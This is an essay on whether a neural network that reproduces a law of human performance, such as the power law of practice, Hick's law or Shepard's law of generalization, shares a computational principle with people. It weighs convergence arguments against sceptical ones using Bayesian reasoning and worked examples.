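# When a Learned Model Matches a Law of Human Performance: Is That Evidence of a Shared Computational Principle?

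## What a match is, and what it could be evidence for

For more than a century psychologists have recorded regularities in how people perform tasks, including how quickly they respond, how often they make mistakes, and how fast they forget. Some of these regularities are steady enough to write as equations, and psychologists call them laws. Over the past few decades researchers have also trained artificial neural networks on versions of the same tasks. A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units, and training changes the strengths of the connections. The trained networks sometimes reproduce the human laws, and some researchers infer that the network and the mind work on a common principle. Others think the match supports a much weaker conclusion. The disagreement belongs partly to cognitive science and partly to the philosophy of science, because it depends on what a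 good fit between a model and data can show.

In the standard example, people get faster at a task as they repeat it, by large steps at first and then by smaller ones. In 1990 the psychologists Cohen, Dunbar and McClelland looked for the same curve in a small neural network that performed the Stroop task. In that task a person sees a colour word in coloured ink, such as GREEN in red, and must either read the word or name the ink. The network had one pathway for words and one for colours. Cohen and colleagues trained it by backpropagation, which adjusts the connections slightly to shrink the difference between the network's output and the correct answer. They ran 100,000 rounds of training on colour naming and stopped at intervals to give the network 100 test trials. Its average response time fell as a power function of practice with an exponent of −0.67, so each tenfold increase in practice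 cut the part of the time that practice could remove to about a fifth. The fit had an R² of 0.99, where 1 is perfect.

They could also explain why the curve flattened. Backpropagation changes connections in proportion to the remaining error, so the changes shrink as the network improves. They never stop, because the output units can approach their targets of 0 and 1 but not reach them. Each unit's response also levels off near its limits, so strengthening an already strong connection has little effect. Two years later, Cohen, Servan-Schreiber and McClelland (1992), in *A parallel distributed processing approach to automaticity*, put both properties on a provisional list of principles for modelling how people process information, but conceded that a formal analysis of their relation to the power law "remains to be done". Because the network's curve comes from the way it learns, and people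 show the same curve, it is easy to infer that people learn in that way too.

The 1990 simulation complicates that step because it produced the power law only when the connections from the input to the middle layer already had sensible values before training. A network that had to learn both layers from scratch improved slowly for a long time, then rapidly in one or more bursts, and only then followed a power law. Cohen and colleagues suggested that the human law might have the same restriction, and hold only where people already have the internal representations that a task requires. That may be right, and psychologists could test it, but the researchers chose the starting values and noted that this choice allowed the network to reproduce the law.

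### Matches and linking hypotheses

A performance law is a regular, usually mathematical relation in human behaviour, such as the speed-up with practice. In the best-known form of that law, the power law of practice, response time falls as a power function of the number of trials. A learned model is a system whose behaviour comes from training on data, such as the Stroop network or, on a much larger scale, a language model like GPT-4. A match occurs when a learned model's output shows the same regularity as human data under a stated method of comparison.

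Whether a model matches human data depends heavily on the stated way of comparing them. A network has no response time in the human sense, because the seconds it takes depend on the computer that runs it. Researchers therefore need a linking hypothesis, a rule that assigns some quantity in the model to the human measurement. Cohen and colleagues let activation build up over repeated processing cycles until the evidence for one answer crossed a threshold, and they used the number of cycles as the response time. In the simulations they compared with human times, they converted cycles to milliseconds by linear regression. The regression also gave a constant of 200 to 500 milliseconds, which they attributed to processes the network left out, such as early vision and speaking.

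Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, describe the linking hypotheses now common in work on large pretrained models. Distance between two items in the model's internal representation may stand for how similar people find them. Surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives a word in its context, may stand for the time a reader needs. Some researchers give the model the same instructions as the participants and compare the answers. Others treat the length of the intermediate text that a model writes before it answers as a measure of mental effort. As Shah and colleagues point out, a fit that is strong under one linking hypothesis may vanish under another, so a match always depends on the linking hypothesis as well as the model.

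Researchers have reported matches for several laws besides the power law of practice. Under Hick's law, the time people take to choose rises with the logarithm of the number of options. Johnson, Krouglova and colleagues (2025), in *Inferring response times of perceptual decisions with Poisson variational autoencoders*, found a roughly logarithmic rise in a network that classifies images of handwritten digits. They measured its response time as the time its uncertainty took to drop below a fixed threshold. In the distance effect, people compare two things faster the further apart they are on a scale, so 2 against 9 takes less time than 2 against 3. *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models* (2023) reports this effect for GPT-3, an early large language model, on numbers and the sizes of animals, though not on months or letters. People also read predictable words faster, and Wilcox, Pimentel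 and colleagues (2023), in *Testing the Predictions of Surprisal Theory in 11 Languages*, reported a robust link between language-model surprisal and reading times across five language families.

These results differ in how closely the model has to match human performance. For reading time, the model gives a number for every word, and those numbers have to track how long people spend on each word. For Hick's law, only the general shape of the curve has to match, and Johnson and colleagues report their model's times in arbitrary units.

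The matches can also be fragile. When the experimenters asked GPT-3 directly which of two numbers was larger, its answers were too certain to show a distance effect, and they had to ask the question in another form. Among newer language models, *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks* (2026) reports higher accuracy for distant pairs than for close ones in 82 of 110 tests that drew on what the models had learned in training. The effect reversed in 15 of 22 models when the test relied on learning from the prompt. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) describes evidence that surprisal tracks human reading time less well as models become larger and more powerful, so better word prediction does not by itself make a model a better match for readers.

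### Three things that "shared principle" can mean

The neuroscientist David Marr proposed in 1982 that one can explain any information-processing system at three levels. The computational level concerns the problem the system solves and what an ideal solution would be. The algorithmic level concerns the representations and procedures the system uses to reach or approximate that solution, and the implementational level concerns the physical parts that carry them out. Marr's example was a cash register, which does arithmetic at the computational level, so the total is the same whatever the order of the goods. Two registers can give the same totals even if one adds in decimal and the other in binary, or one is made of gears and the other of chips. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies the scheme to AI and illustrates it with bird flight, where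 aerodynamics constrains every species but some flap and others soar.

The phrase "shared computational principle" can refer to any of these three levels, despite the word "computational", and the claim differs with each. It may mean a shared problem, in which people and the model face the same task or the same sort of environment, and any system that copes with it will produce the curve. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (Novikov, 2026) gives a mathematical version of this for practice, in which a learner improves along an exponential curve if it meets all situations equally often, and along a power-law curve if it meets a few constantly and many others rarely.

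It may also mean a shared algorithm. One such claim is that people, like the Stroop network, change in proportion to their remaining error. Barman, Starenky and colleagues (2026) make another in *The Geometry of Forgetting*. They stored facts as embeddings, lists of numbers that place items with similar meanings close together, and retrieved them by closeness. Retrieval got worse with the age of the fact along a power function whose exponent was 0.46, compared with about 0.5 in people. "These results are not an analogy," they write. They set biology aside and think people and machines share a way of organising and retrieving information. Some caution is needed, because the agreement with people depends on how many competing memories the simulation contains. The exponent was about 0.009 with no competitors and reached 0.46 after they added 10,000.

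Claiming a shared mechanism goes further still, because it means claiming that the physical parts work alike. The model of Johnson and colleagues comes closer to this than most, because its simulated neurons communicate in discrete spikes, as real ones do. The Stroop network does not come close. Cohen and colleagues gave it a single input unit for each colour to keep the model simple, so its power-law curve is not evidence about brain cells.

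Accepting one of these claims does not commit anyone to the next. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, report that several critics of language models as models of human language object on these grounds, arguing that agreement in behaviour at the computational level does not by itself justify conclusions about algorithm or implementation. Futrell and Mahowald reply that networks with different designs can converge on similar representations, which then make good hypotheses about the brain. That is a fair reply, but a good hypothesis still needs evidence, and the question is how much of it a match provides.

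### How far a match should move a belief

Evidence supports a hypothesis to the extent that it is more probable if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. For a match, this gives a ratio: the probability of the match if the principle is shared, divided by the probability of the match if it is not. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, then says:

odds after the match = odds before the match × P(match | shared) / P(match | not shared)

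A match is strong evidence of a shared principle only if it is much more likely when the model shares the principle than when it does not. In an invented example, 20 of 100 learned models share the principle with people, so the probability that any one of them does is 20% before testing. Suppose first that nearly every model reproduces the law, with a match 95% of the time if the model shares the principle and 90% of the time if it does not. Then 19 of the 20 match, as do 72 of the 80, and a match raises the probability only to 19 in 91, or about 21%. If the law is instead hard to reproduce by accident, and those rates are 90% and 10%, then 18 of the 20 match but only 8 of the 80, and a match raises the probability to 18 in 26, or about 69%.

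The probability of a match given a shared principle is nearly the same in the two cases, and slightly lower in the one where the match is informative. The difference in how informative the match is comes entirely from the probability of a match without a shared principle.

By the same arithmetic, a model that fails to match the easy law has a one in nine chance, about 11%, of sharing the principle. So a failure lowers the belief much more than a success raises it. Cohen and colleagues mention a suggestion, which they trace to the psychologist Gordon Logan, that any serious model of automatic skill must show the power law of practice. That requirement is sensible by this arithmetic, even if meeting it is only weak evidence that a model shares the principle.

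Most of the dispute is over how likely a match is without a shared principle. Novikov argues that three distinct mechanisms generate learning curves of indistinguishable shape, which would make such a match likely if "principle" means algorithm. Fitting a model to the human data also makes a match more likely. Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, taught 207 people to sort pictures of bugs by a rule with exceptions, and trained one network on each person's exact sequence of trials. The accuracy curves of people and networks look much alike, but some resemblance was inevitable because the researchers tried a range of learning rates and noise levels and kept the settings that came closest to the human accuracy data. Fitting is less of a concern for their finding that people learned the exceptions better when the rule came first and the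 exceptions were introduced gradually, because the networks showed the same benefit in 34 of the 35 settings tried.

Johnson and colleagues did not fit their digit classifier to human responses, which should lower the chance that it would match them without the supposed principle. Some chance remains because they took the rule that turns uncertainty into response time from *Information-Theoretic Neural Decoding Reproduces Several Laws of Human Behavior* (Christie, Johnson and Schrater, 2023), which had already used it to obtain Hick's law. Building variants that lack the principle and counting how many still match would estimate this chance more directly. Shah and colleagues recommend comparisons of this kind, and hold that a match in a single model is at most a "proof of possibility".

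Researchers fall into roughly three camps on what a match shows. Some think it is evidence of a shared principle, especially when one stated principle yields several laws. Christie and colleagues, for example, derived Hick's law, the power law of practice and the Stroop effect from a single account of how long it takes to decode neural signals. Others think a match shows only that the outputs are similar. *LLMorphism* (2026) describes the step from similar language to similar cognition as "not logically valid". That is true, but evidence can make a conclusion more probable without entailing it. A third group, including Novikov, thinks a match is mainly evidence about the environment, because the shape of a learning curve depends more on how often the learner meets each situation than on the learner.

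## The case that a match is evidence of a shared principle

Anyone who takes a match as evidence of a shared principle needs a reason to think the match would be unlikely without one. Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, draw theirs from the philosopher Ronald Giere's account of the discovery of the structure of DNA. Giere argued that the pattern of spots in X-ray photographs of DNA supported the double helix because a helix would very probably produce that pattern and a very different molecule would probably not. Cao and Yamins apply this reasoning to neural networks that predict the activity of brain cells. They argue that there are vastly more ways to get such predictions wrong than right, so a network that succeeds probably has something important in common with the brain.

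The argument depends on an explanation of why two systems with such different origins would resemble each other, and the usual explanation is convergence. Fins evolved separately in several animal lineages, and they are alike in the ways that matter for swimming. Similarly, a network and a person who face similar demands may arrive at similar solutions. The comparison only works if the researchers did not build the human regularity into the network or tune the network to produce it.

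### Why hard tasks should leave few solutions

Cao and Yamins call their version of convergence the contravariance principle. It holds that the harder a task is, the fewer systems can do it, and the more alike those systems are likely to be. In their example, very many networks can tell apart two simple shapes on a plain grey background, including networks that look nothing like a visual system. Far fewer can sort photographs of the real world into 1,000 categories. Since monkeys and people also recognise objects in cluttered scenes, a network that can do so is more likely to be a good model of how they see.

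Cao and Yamins define task A as harder than task B if every system that solves A also solves B. The systems that solve A are then a subset of those that solve B, which is why they describe the principle as a tautology. But a match is evidence of a shared principle only if the systems that solve a hard task are similar, and the definition doesn't guarantee that. A hard task might eliminate everything except two very different designs. Cao and Yamins accept that a task may have several solutions, and that accidents of ancestry may have shaped an animal's brain more than the demands of the task did. For object recognition, they offer evidence that the task tightly constrains the solution. Networks trained only on labelled images predicted the activity of cells in the monkey visual system better than untrained networks, shallower networks and even real neurons from other brain areas did.

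Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, try to close the gap with mathematics. They start from a loose kind of similarity, in which weighted sums of one network's units, plus a constant, reproduce the units of the other. Two networks can be similar in this way without any single unit in one resembling a single unit in the other. Yamins and Nayebi prove that if two networks are loosely similar at two neighbouring layers, many units in the earlier layer must also match one to one:

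share of units that match ≥ m / d

Here d is the number of units in the layer. The difficulty of the task is measured by m, the smallest number of units that a network of that design must use to solve it. A network uses a unit, roughly, if the inputs push the unit both above and below its threshold and the next layer depends on the result. If a layer has 100 units and no network of that design can do the task with fewer than 60, at least 60% of the units match. If the task is easy and needs only five units, the guarantee is only that at least 5% match.

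A further theorem accounts for the loose similarity. If two networks agree at the final layer and have no redundant units, they must also agree at the layer before it, and so on back towards the input, with a vanishingly small set of exceptions. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that artificial networks and brains will probably inevitably converge if both are minimal solutions to a hard enough task. They leave open whether real networks and brains are minimal, and whether training tends to lead towards the exceptions.

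Even if those conditions hold, the theorems support inferences from performance laws less strongly than inferences from brain recordings. They assume that the two networks give at least approximately the same outputs for all the task's inputs. A match on the power law of practice shows only that two systems have similar average response times at each stage of practice, and they can share those averages while differing on many individual trials. Psychologists also found many of their laws with simple tasks, like pressing a button or naming a colour, and Cao and Yamins warn against simplified tasks because so many different systems can solve them and fit the data. By their reasoning, a power-law curve in the Stroop network is weak evidence of a shared principle.

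Yamins and Nayebi cite work by Huang and colleagues on recurrent networks, whose units feed back into one another. Harder tasks made the activity of separately trained networks more alike but their connection strengths more different. This supports a shared algorithm but counts against expecting a shared physical mechanism.

### Shepard's law of generalization

A match is also harder to dismiss as coincidence when someone has derived the law from a stated principle. The psychologist Roger Shepard did this in 1987 for generalization, which means applying what one has learned about one thing to similar things. For example, a bird that gets sick from a red berry has to decide whether to eat a slightly paler one. Psychologists can arrange such items in a "psychological space", where distance represents how different they seem to the learner. The tendency to give the same response to a new item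 falls off roughly exponentially with its distance from the old one.

Shepard and Kannappan outlined the reasoning in *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization* in 1990. Objects come in kinds, and members of a kind share important properties, such as being poisonous. Each kind occupies a region of the space. The bird knows that the red berry lies inside a poisonous region, but not the region's location or size. The best it can do is consider every region that could contain the red berry and work out how many of them, weighted by probability, also contain the pale one.

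The calculation is short if the space is a single line, so that a region is an interval of some length s. Slide the interval along the line. It covers the old item over a stretch of positions of length s. It covers both the old item and a new one at distance d over a stretch of length s − d, provided s is greater than d. If p(s) is the probability density of each length, the probability that the new item belongs to the same region is

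g(d) = [∫ from d to ∞ of (s − d)·p(s) ds] / [∫ from 0 to ∞ of s·p(s) ds]

Suppose the learner knows only the average length, 1/μ. The distribution that assumes least beyond that average is p(s) = μ·e^(−μs), and the formula then reduces to g(d) = e^(−μd), which is the exponential law. If the average length is ten units, a new item ten units away has a 37% chance of sharing the property, and one twenty units away has a 14% chance. Other assumptions about length give similar curves. For example, if every length up to some maximum L is equally likely, g(d) = (1 − d/L)², which also drops steeply and then flattens.

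Shepard already knew the shape of the curve he wanted to explain, but his argument left him little to adjust to fit it. The argument also has implications beyond people, because it rests on what the world is like, not on how brains work. *Shepard's Universal Law Supported by Honeybees in Spatial Generalization* reports that bees follow the law when they generalize about places, both by distance from a landmark and by direction to it. Bees and people have very different brains, so the natural conclusion is that they face the same problem and have both found something close to the best solution. The result doesn't show that they use the same algorithm.

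A learned model that produced the exponential curve without being built to do so would support the same conclusion. Shepard and Kannappan's network is not an example, because its hidden units stood for regions of different sizes and they set the connections to those units to weaken exponentially with size. But the network also showed an effect they had not set by hand. After training on ten responses in a row with the same boundary between right and wrong items, it generalized less across that boundary on its next response. The theory implied that repeated experience would sharpen a boundary like this.

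### Chunking and the power law of practice

A version of this argument appeared in artificial intelligence well before modern neural networks. In *Learning by Chunking* (1982), the computer scientists Rosenbloom and Newell argued that the power law of practice holds in so many tasks that a single mechanism must produce it. They proposed chunking, in which a learner comes to treat several familiar items as one. They wrote a program that learned by chunking and gave it a task on which people had improved along a power law for more than 75,000 trials. In this task, a person sees a row of ten lights, some of them on, and presses the buttons for the lit ones. There are 1,023 possible combinations.

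The program was a production system, a set of if-then rules that act on a shared working memory. At first it handled a trial one light at a time, picking out the light, finding the matching button and pressing it. Whenever it handled two patterns in a row, it could store the pair as a chunk and from then on handle the pair in a single pass. Chunks could combine into bigger ones. Rosenbloom and Newell estimated that each trial took 13 cycles of the program plus 31 for every pattern, so a trial with five patterns took 168 cycles and a trial with one took 44.

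The improvement slows down because large patterns are rare. If the combinations come up equally often, a particular state of two lights occurs about once in four trials, a particular state of five about once in 32, and a particular state of all ten once in 1,023. The small chunks that the program learns early therefore save time on many trials, while the larger chunks it learns later can be used less often. Since the program acquires chunks at a roughly steady rate, each further trial of practice speeds it up less.

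Rosenbloom and Newell did not write a power function into their program, but a simulation of 72,633 trials still produced a power-law curve. This is weaker evidence than it sounds. The full program was so slow that they ran it on only nine trials, with five lights. The long curve came from a faster simulation that estimated how many cycles the program would have needed. Without a limit on learning, the simulated learner would have mastered the whole task within three or four passes through the 1,023 combinations, so they let it learn a chunk on only 1% of the occasions when it could have, and they report the curve for that setting alone. They had also chosen chunking to explain the power law, so a power-law curve is less surprising than it would be from a program written for another purpose.

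In 1988 Logan argued that any serious theory of skill must yield the power function, and his own theory did so without chunking. In his theory, a person stores a separate memory of the solution each time they do a task. The next time, these memories race and the fastest one determines the response. The more memories there are, the faster the winner is likely to be, though each extra memory helps less than the one before. Chunking, racing memories and the shrinking errors of the Stroop network are different algorithms, so meeting Logan's requirement cannot show which of them people use. The requirement also assumes that people follow a power law, which later evidence about individual learners has made doubtful.

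### Two recent matches

More recent studies try to match several human findings with one model, which makes it easier to separate what the researchers put in from what came out. One of them concerns the order of lessons. People learn some material better when examples of the same kind are grouped in blocks, and other material better when the examples are shuffled. Psychologists have often explained this by proposing two learning systems, one that looks for rules and one that adjusts gradually. Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025), in *Parallel trade-offs in human cognition and neural networks*, reproduced both effects with a single network.

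Russin and colleagues used a transformer, the design behind large language models, because it can learn in two ways. In-weight learning changes the network's connections in response to errors, while in-context learning leaves them fixed and the network works out a new task from examples in its input. They gave the network items that varied on two features, with eight values each, to sort into two categories. It studied 32 of the 64 items and then classified the rest. In one version a single feature decided the category, and in the other both features did. In the human study they were modelling, people did better with items in blocks when there was a simple rule (an effect of 0.47 standard deviations) and better with items shuffled when there was not (0.33).

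A network that could learn only by changing its connections always did better when the items were shuffled. When the items came in blocks, learning category B overwrote what it had learned about category A. Russin and colleagues then trained a network on 12,000 other sorting tasks until it could learn new ones in context. On a new task with a simple rule, it did better with blocks. When there was no simple rule, in-context learning failed, the errors triggered changes to the connections, and the advantage of shuffling came back.

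We learn little about people from the network's advantage with blocks, because all 12,000 training tasks had simple rules and came in blocks, and Russin and colleagues confirmed that this was the cause. The other effects are more interesting because the researchers did not train for them. The shuffling advantage and a trade-off between quick learning and lasting memory both came from the way networks forget. When the researchers cut off some of the network's access to the examples in its input, it made more errors, changed its connections more, and remembered the material better once the examples were gone. People who learn under a heavier load on working memory also remember better later.

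Russin and colleagues also tested two language models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, on a task in which an animal's colour and species determined its position on a grid. In the human version, 47 of 58 people who studied in blocks could work out the positions of new animals, against 36 of 60 who studied in shuffled order. The language models also did better with blocks, though nobody had trained them on anything like this task. This match seems to support the convergence view. However, Russin and colleagues raise the possibility that the models do better with blocks because they learned from text that people wrote, and people may arrange their writing in ways that suit human minds.

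The curriculum study by Rubruck and colleagues faces less of this difficulty because its networks never saw human text. It used pictures of eight bugs, which varied in three features with two versions each. One feature was enough to classify six of the bugs, and the other two bugs were exceptions. Each network followed one participant's sequence of 240 trials, so differences between the network and the participant cannot come from the materials. Some participants saw the exceptions gradually, some saw them mixed in throughout, and some saw many at the start and none at the end. After training, Rubruck and colleagues worked out which strategy each learner was using. The percentages are the shares of learners who had learned both the rule and its exceptions.

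| Order of exceptions | People | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced gradually | 65.3% | 51.4% |
| Mixed in throughout | 44.4% | 41.3% |
| Withdrawn gradually | 19.4% | 29.2% |

The schedules rank in the same order in both columns, but the gap between the best and worst is only about half as large in the networks. Some of this agreement was to be expected, because the researchers had fitted the networks, including their rate of random responses, to human accuracy under all three schedules.

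Rubruck and colleagues' second experiment provides the stronger evidence. In the networks, early training on a simple rule had compressed the internal representation of the bugs until it captured little besides that rule, and introducing exceptions gradually helped to undo this. They inferred that a learner who had already learned a simpler rule should gain more from the gradual schedule. To test this, they first trained learners on other bugs, using either a one-feature rule or a rule that depended on two features in combination. They kept the network settings from the first experiment and refitted only the two rates of random responding. The gradual schedule improved the networks' accuracy on exceptions by 5.1 percentage points after the one-feature rule and by 1.8 after the two-feature rule.

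The researchers found the same pattern in 1,027 new participants. After the one-feature rule, the gradual schedule raised the share who learned both the rule and the exceptions from 41.7% to 78.8%. After the two-feature rule, it raised the share from 51.4% to 73.4%. The statistical evidence for the difference between these gains is moderate (p = 0.012), but the researchers had not adjusted the networks to produce it. To test their explanation, they froze the networks' hidden layer so that no squeezing could happen, and the type of earlier training no longer made a difference.

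This comes closer than the other examples to evidence of a shared algorithm, at the level of "learn the simple rule, then recover what it left out". But the gradual schedule made people better at the ordinary bugs as well as the exceptions, whereas the networks got slightly worse at the ordinary ones. Rubruck and colleagues also could observe the squeezing directly only in the networks, and had to infer it in people from response times.

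### Are better models more human-like?

If the convergence view is right that hard tasks have only a few solutions, and people have found one of them, then models should become more like people as they get better at those tasks. Yamins and Nayebi note that, among networks for vision, hearing and language, the ones that perform better also tend to predict neural recordings better.

Reading times do not fit the trend. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* gives evidence that surprisal tracks them less well as models grow. Shah and colleagues say more cautiously that larger models do not necessarily predict reading times better, but the prediction fails either way. One possible reason is that a large model is trained on far more text than any person could read, so it assigns high probability to names and phrases that would surprise a human reader.

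Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, found another way in which a better model can be less human-like. A base model has learned only to predict text. Developers then turn it into an assistant by post-training, which usually includes rewarding the kinds of answers that human raters prefer. Shapira and colleagues compared 120 base models with their post-trained versions on 10,050 decisions people made in games of bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and repeated cooperation. For each decision, they gave the model the history of the game and measured how well its probabilities for the possible moves correlated with what the person did. They excluded comparisons in which neither model reached a correlation of 0.3, or in which either model put less than 80% of its probability, on average, on the possible moves. The base model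 did better in 213 of the remaining 235 comparisons. The gap also widened with model size. In bargaining, the median difference in correlation rose from 0.22 for models with fewer than 3 billion parameters to 0.36 for those with 14 billion or more.

The result reversed when there was no history. Post-trained models did better in 57 of 71 comparisons on games played once, in 62 of 90 on choices between lotteries, and in the opening round of three of the repeated games. Shapira and colleagues think that post-training pushes a model towards what people ought to do. In games played once, the post-trained models' predictions were closer to the Nash equilibrium, the combination of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own choice, and people's choices were also fairly close to it. In longer games people bluff and retaliate, and the base models captured this better.

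Defenders of the convergence view can answer both findings with Cao and Yamins's argument that two systems should have similar solutions only to the extent that they do the same task with the same resources. A model trained on a vast amount of text has different resources from a human reader, and a model trained to please raters has a different goal from a player in a bargaining game. Shapira and colleagues add that post-training seems to change which behaviour a model expresses rather than what it knows, since a model that had lost knowledge would do worse everywhere. This is the distinction between competence, what a system is able to do, and performance, what it does in a particular test. The same may be true of reading, since Shah and colleagues note that surprisal calculated from a model's middle layers sometimes matches people better than surprisal from its final layer.

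The reply is reasonable, but it makes the view harder to test. Cao and Yamins also argue the reverse, that accurate predictions on a hard problem make it more likely that the tasks and constraints are similar. But if a good fit is the evidence that the tasks are similar, their similarity cannot also be the reason to expect a good fit. Choosing among a model's layers after seeing the human data also gives researchers more chances to find a match. Researchers can avoid these problems by stating beforehand which differences in task should make a model less human-like. Shapira and colleagues did something close to this. They reasoned that post-training should help where people behave roughly as the textbooks recommend, and results on the single games and the lotteries could have proved them wrong.

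## The case that a match shows only similar outputs

Sceptics can accept every result described so far. They object to the step from a match to a claim about how the model or the mind works. Written out as a deduction, the step is:

1. If the mechanism is shared, the behaviour matches.
2. The behaviour matches.
3. Therefore the mechanism is shared.

Both premises can be true while the conclusion is false. A car with an empty tank won't start, but a car may also fail to start because its battery is flat. Logicians call this mistake affirming the consequent. "Mechanism" here covers both an algorithm and the physical parts that carry it out, so a sceptic can doubt that the model and the person share a mechanism and still grant that they face the same problem.

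Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, translated published claims about neural networks and brains into formal logic. As they read the literature, researchers often seem to assume that if a model correlates with human behaviour or brain activity, then it does what people do. Arguments from this rule are valid, but the rule itself is faulty. It implies that a network that does not do what people do will not correlate with human data. Yet networks that correlate well with human data also make mistakes that no person would. For example, a network may classify a panda as a gibbon after someone alters the photograph too slightly for people to notice. Researchers then usually conclude that the network needs different training or a different design, and they still accept the correlation. Guest and Martin think nobody explicitly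 believes the rule about something as complex as a brain. The defensible rule is that if a model does what people do, then it will correlate with human data, and it is a fallacy to infer from this rule that a model that correlates with human data does what people do.

Many modellers are more careful and write, for instance, that a close match "suggests" a model "may" resemble the human system. Guest and Martin accept that such hedges can make the argument probabilistic, but they doubt that readers always notice. They also object when researchers write that a network "explains" brain activity after finding only a correlation.

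### Two procedures with one curve

A model can match a law of human performance without sharing the computational principle behind it, because different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. Philosophers call this multiple realizability. Guest and Martin's example is a pair of clocks, one clockwork and one digital, that look identical and show the same time. The clockwork one needs winding, but it would be a mistake to infer from the matching faces that the digital one does too.

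The same thing can happen with the power law of practice. Suppose that two learners practise the same sum. The first works by a simplified version of Logan's theory, with one racing memory of the answer for each past trial. The time that each memory takes is random and averages two seconds, and the chance that it has not arrived after t seconds is e^(−t/2). The learner is still waiting only if none of the N memories has arrived, and the chance of that is the single chance multiplied by itself N times:

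P(no answer after t seconds) = (e^(−t/2))^N = e^(−Nt/2)

This is the formula for a time that averages 2/N seconds, where N is the number of memories. The average follows a power law with an exponent of −1, falling from two seconds with one memory to half a second with four and a tenth of a second with twenty.

The second learner has only one memory. Each trial increases its retrieval speed by the same amount, so after N trials it has N times its original speed. The chance that it has not been retrieved after t seconds is e^(−Nt/2), the same as for the first learner. The two learners therefore have the same average time and the same proportion of fast and slow responses at every stage of practice, and no amount of timing data from ordinary practice could tell them apart. Erasing one memory at random after twenty trials would distinguish them, because the first learner would slow down by about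 5% and the second would have no stored answer left.

If the first learner is a person and the second is a model, the match is perfect, but they do not share an algorithm.

### The ascription fallacy

Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, describe a related mistake as the "ascription fallacy" and credit Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*. The mistake is to see that a machine performs as people do and then explain its performance with the theory that explains theirs. The Stroop network's speed-up, for example, follows a power law, as Logan's theory predicts for people. But it would be wrong to explain the network's curve by racing memories, because the network keeps no record of individual trials.

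Da Pelo and colleagues mainly target Centaur, a language model trained further on people's choices in psychology experiments. They see the same leap in the other direction, when researchers use a model's learned features to explain human thinking. Inferring from the curve alone that people learn as the Stroop network does, by reducing their errors, would be an example.

Guest and Martin's argument applies to any model, while Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue specifically that language models work differently from people. They describe text generation as a random walk on a graph whose points are tokens, the words and word fragments a model handles, and whose links carry the probability of moving from one to the next. A larger model estimates those probabilities better, but in their view it still does the same thing. They divide human judgment into seven stages and find a "fault line" between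 people and models at each. In their account, a person starts from the senses and the social situation, draws on remembered events, goals and ideas of cause and effect, and can notice uncertainty and withhold judgment. A language model starts from text, draws on statistical associations and has to produce some output. The other two fault lines concern how each breaks up its input and whether a judgment expresses values.

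These differences lower the odds of a shared mechanism before anyone looks at the match. The argument is legitimate, but some of the differences are more convincing than others. A text-only model plainly has no sense organs. The claim that models lack any genuine reasoning is much weaker. Part of the evidence for it is that models do worse on unfamiliar or hypothetical causal questions, but people also do worse on unfamiliar problems. The comparison is also uneven because it describes people in psychological terms and models in mechanical ones. Describing a brain as cells passing signals to one another would also leave out goals and reasons.

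Futrell and Mahowald object to this kind of argument about language. They say that concluding a system can represent only strings because it was trained on strings of words is like concluding that people can represent only patterns of sound because they learn language by listening. They cite experiments in which researchers changed a model's internal activity and found evidence that it represents the hierarchical structure of sentences. We therefore can't tell which algorithm a model has learned from its training objective alone.

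Sceptics also need to say how much similarity would satisfy them. Da Pelo and colleagues concede that an exact replica is unattainable, and conclude that researchers have to choose a level of description and require agreement there. For the Stroop network that level is the algorithm, since the network's parts are obviously unlike a brain's.

### High scores and failed experiments

So far the sceptics have argued that matching behaviour could hide an underlying difference. In vision, psychologists have found such a difference. *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, 2022) reviews the evidence for the claim that neural networks trained to classify photographs are the best models of how people recognise objects. Much of that evidence consists of scores on benchmarks such as Brain-Score, which rates networks by how well they predict the behaviour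 and brain activity of people and monkeys looking at images.

The images in these benchmarks differ in many ways at once. Faces, for example, share a shape but also tend to share colours and textures, so a good prediction does not show which of these the network uses. One of the studies in Brain-Score separated such features, with 17 kinds of altered image, but the behavioural score averages over all of them. Bowers and colleagues would rather test models with controlled experiments, which change one thing about the image and compare the results.

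One such experiment tested shape against texture by giving a picture of a cat the skin of an elephant. People call it a cat, but a standard network classified it as an elephant with 64% confidence, and "cat" was not among its three most likely answers. In ordinary photographs, shape and texture usually lead to the same answer, since things shaped like elephants generally have elephant skin. A network can therefore do well on a benchmark while relying on texture, which people largely ignore.

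Training can make networks rely more on shape, which suggests that their weaker reliance on it might come from their training data. In a test of this reported by Bowers and colleagues, experimenters trained networks to use shape, then taught them new objects that they could classify either by shape or by another feature, such as the colour of one segment. The networks switched to the other feature, even when the experimenters had frozen 49 of the 50 layers. People relied on shape and could not learn some of the other features at all.

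A second failure concerns how parts fit together. Participants learned to identify simple figures made of connected lines, then saw two kinds of altered figure. In one, a single line had moved so that it joined its neighbour from below instead of above, or the reverse. In the other, two lines had moved, which changed more of the picture but kept all such relations the same. In five experiments, people often mistook the second kind for the original but rarely mistook the first. Networks mistook both for the original, even after explicit training on relations of this sort.

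These failures are stronger evidence than the benchmark scores. If a shared mechanism implies matching behaviour, then a mismatch refutes the shared mechanism, and this deduction is valid, unlike the one from a match. In practice, a defender can blame the training or the way the experimenters compared the two systems, so one failure is rarely conclusive. Each failure also bears on a particular claim. A network that relies on texture does not recognise objects as people do, but it might still share an algorithm with them for detecting edges.

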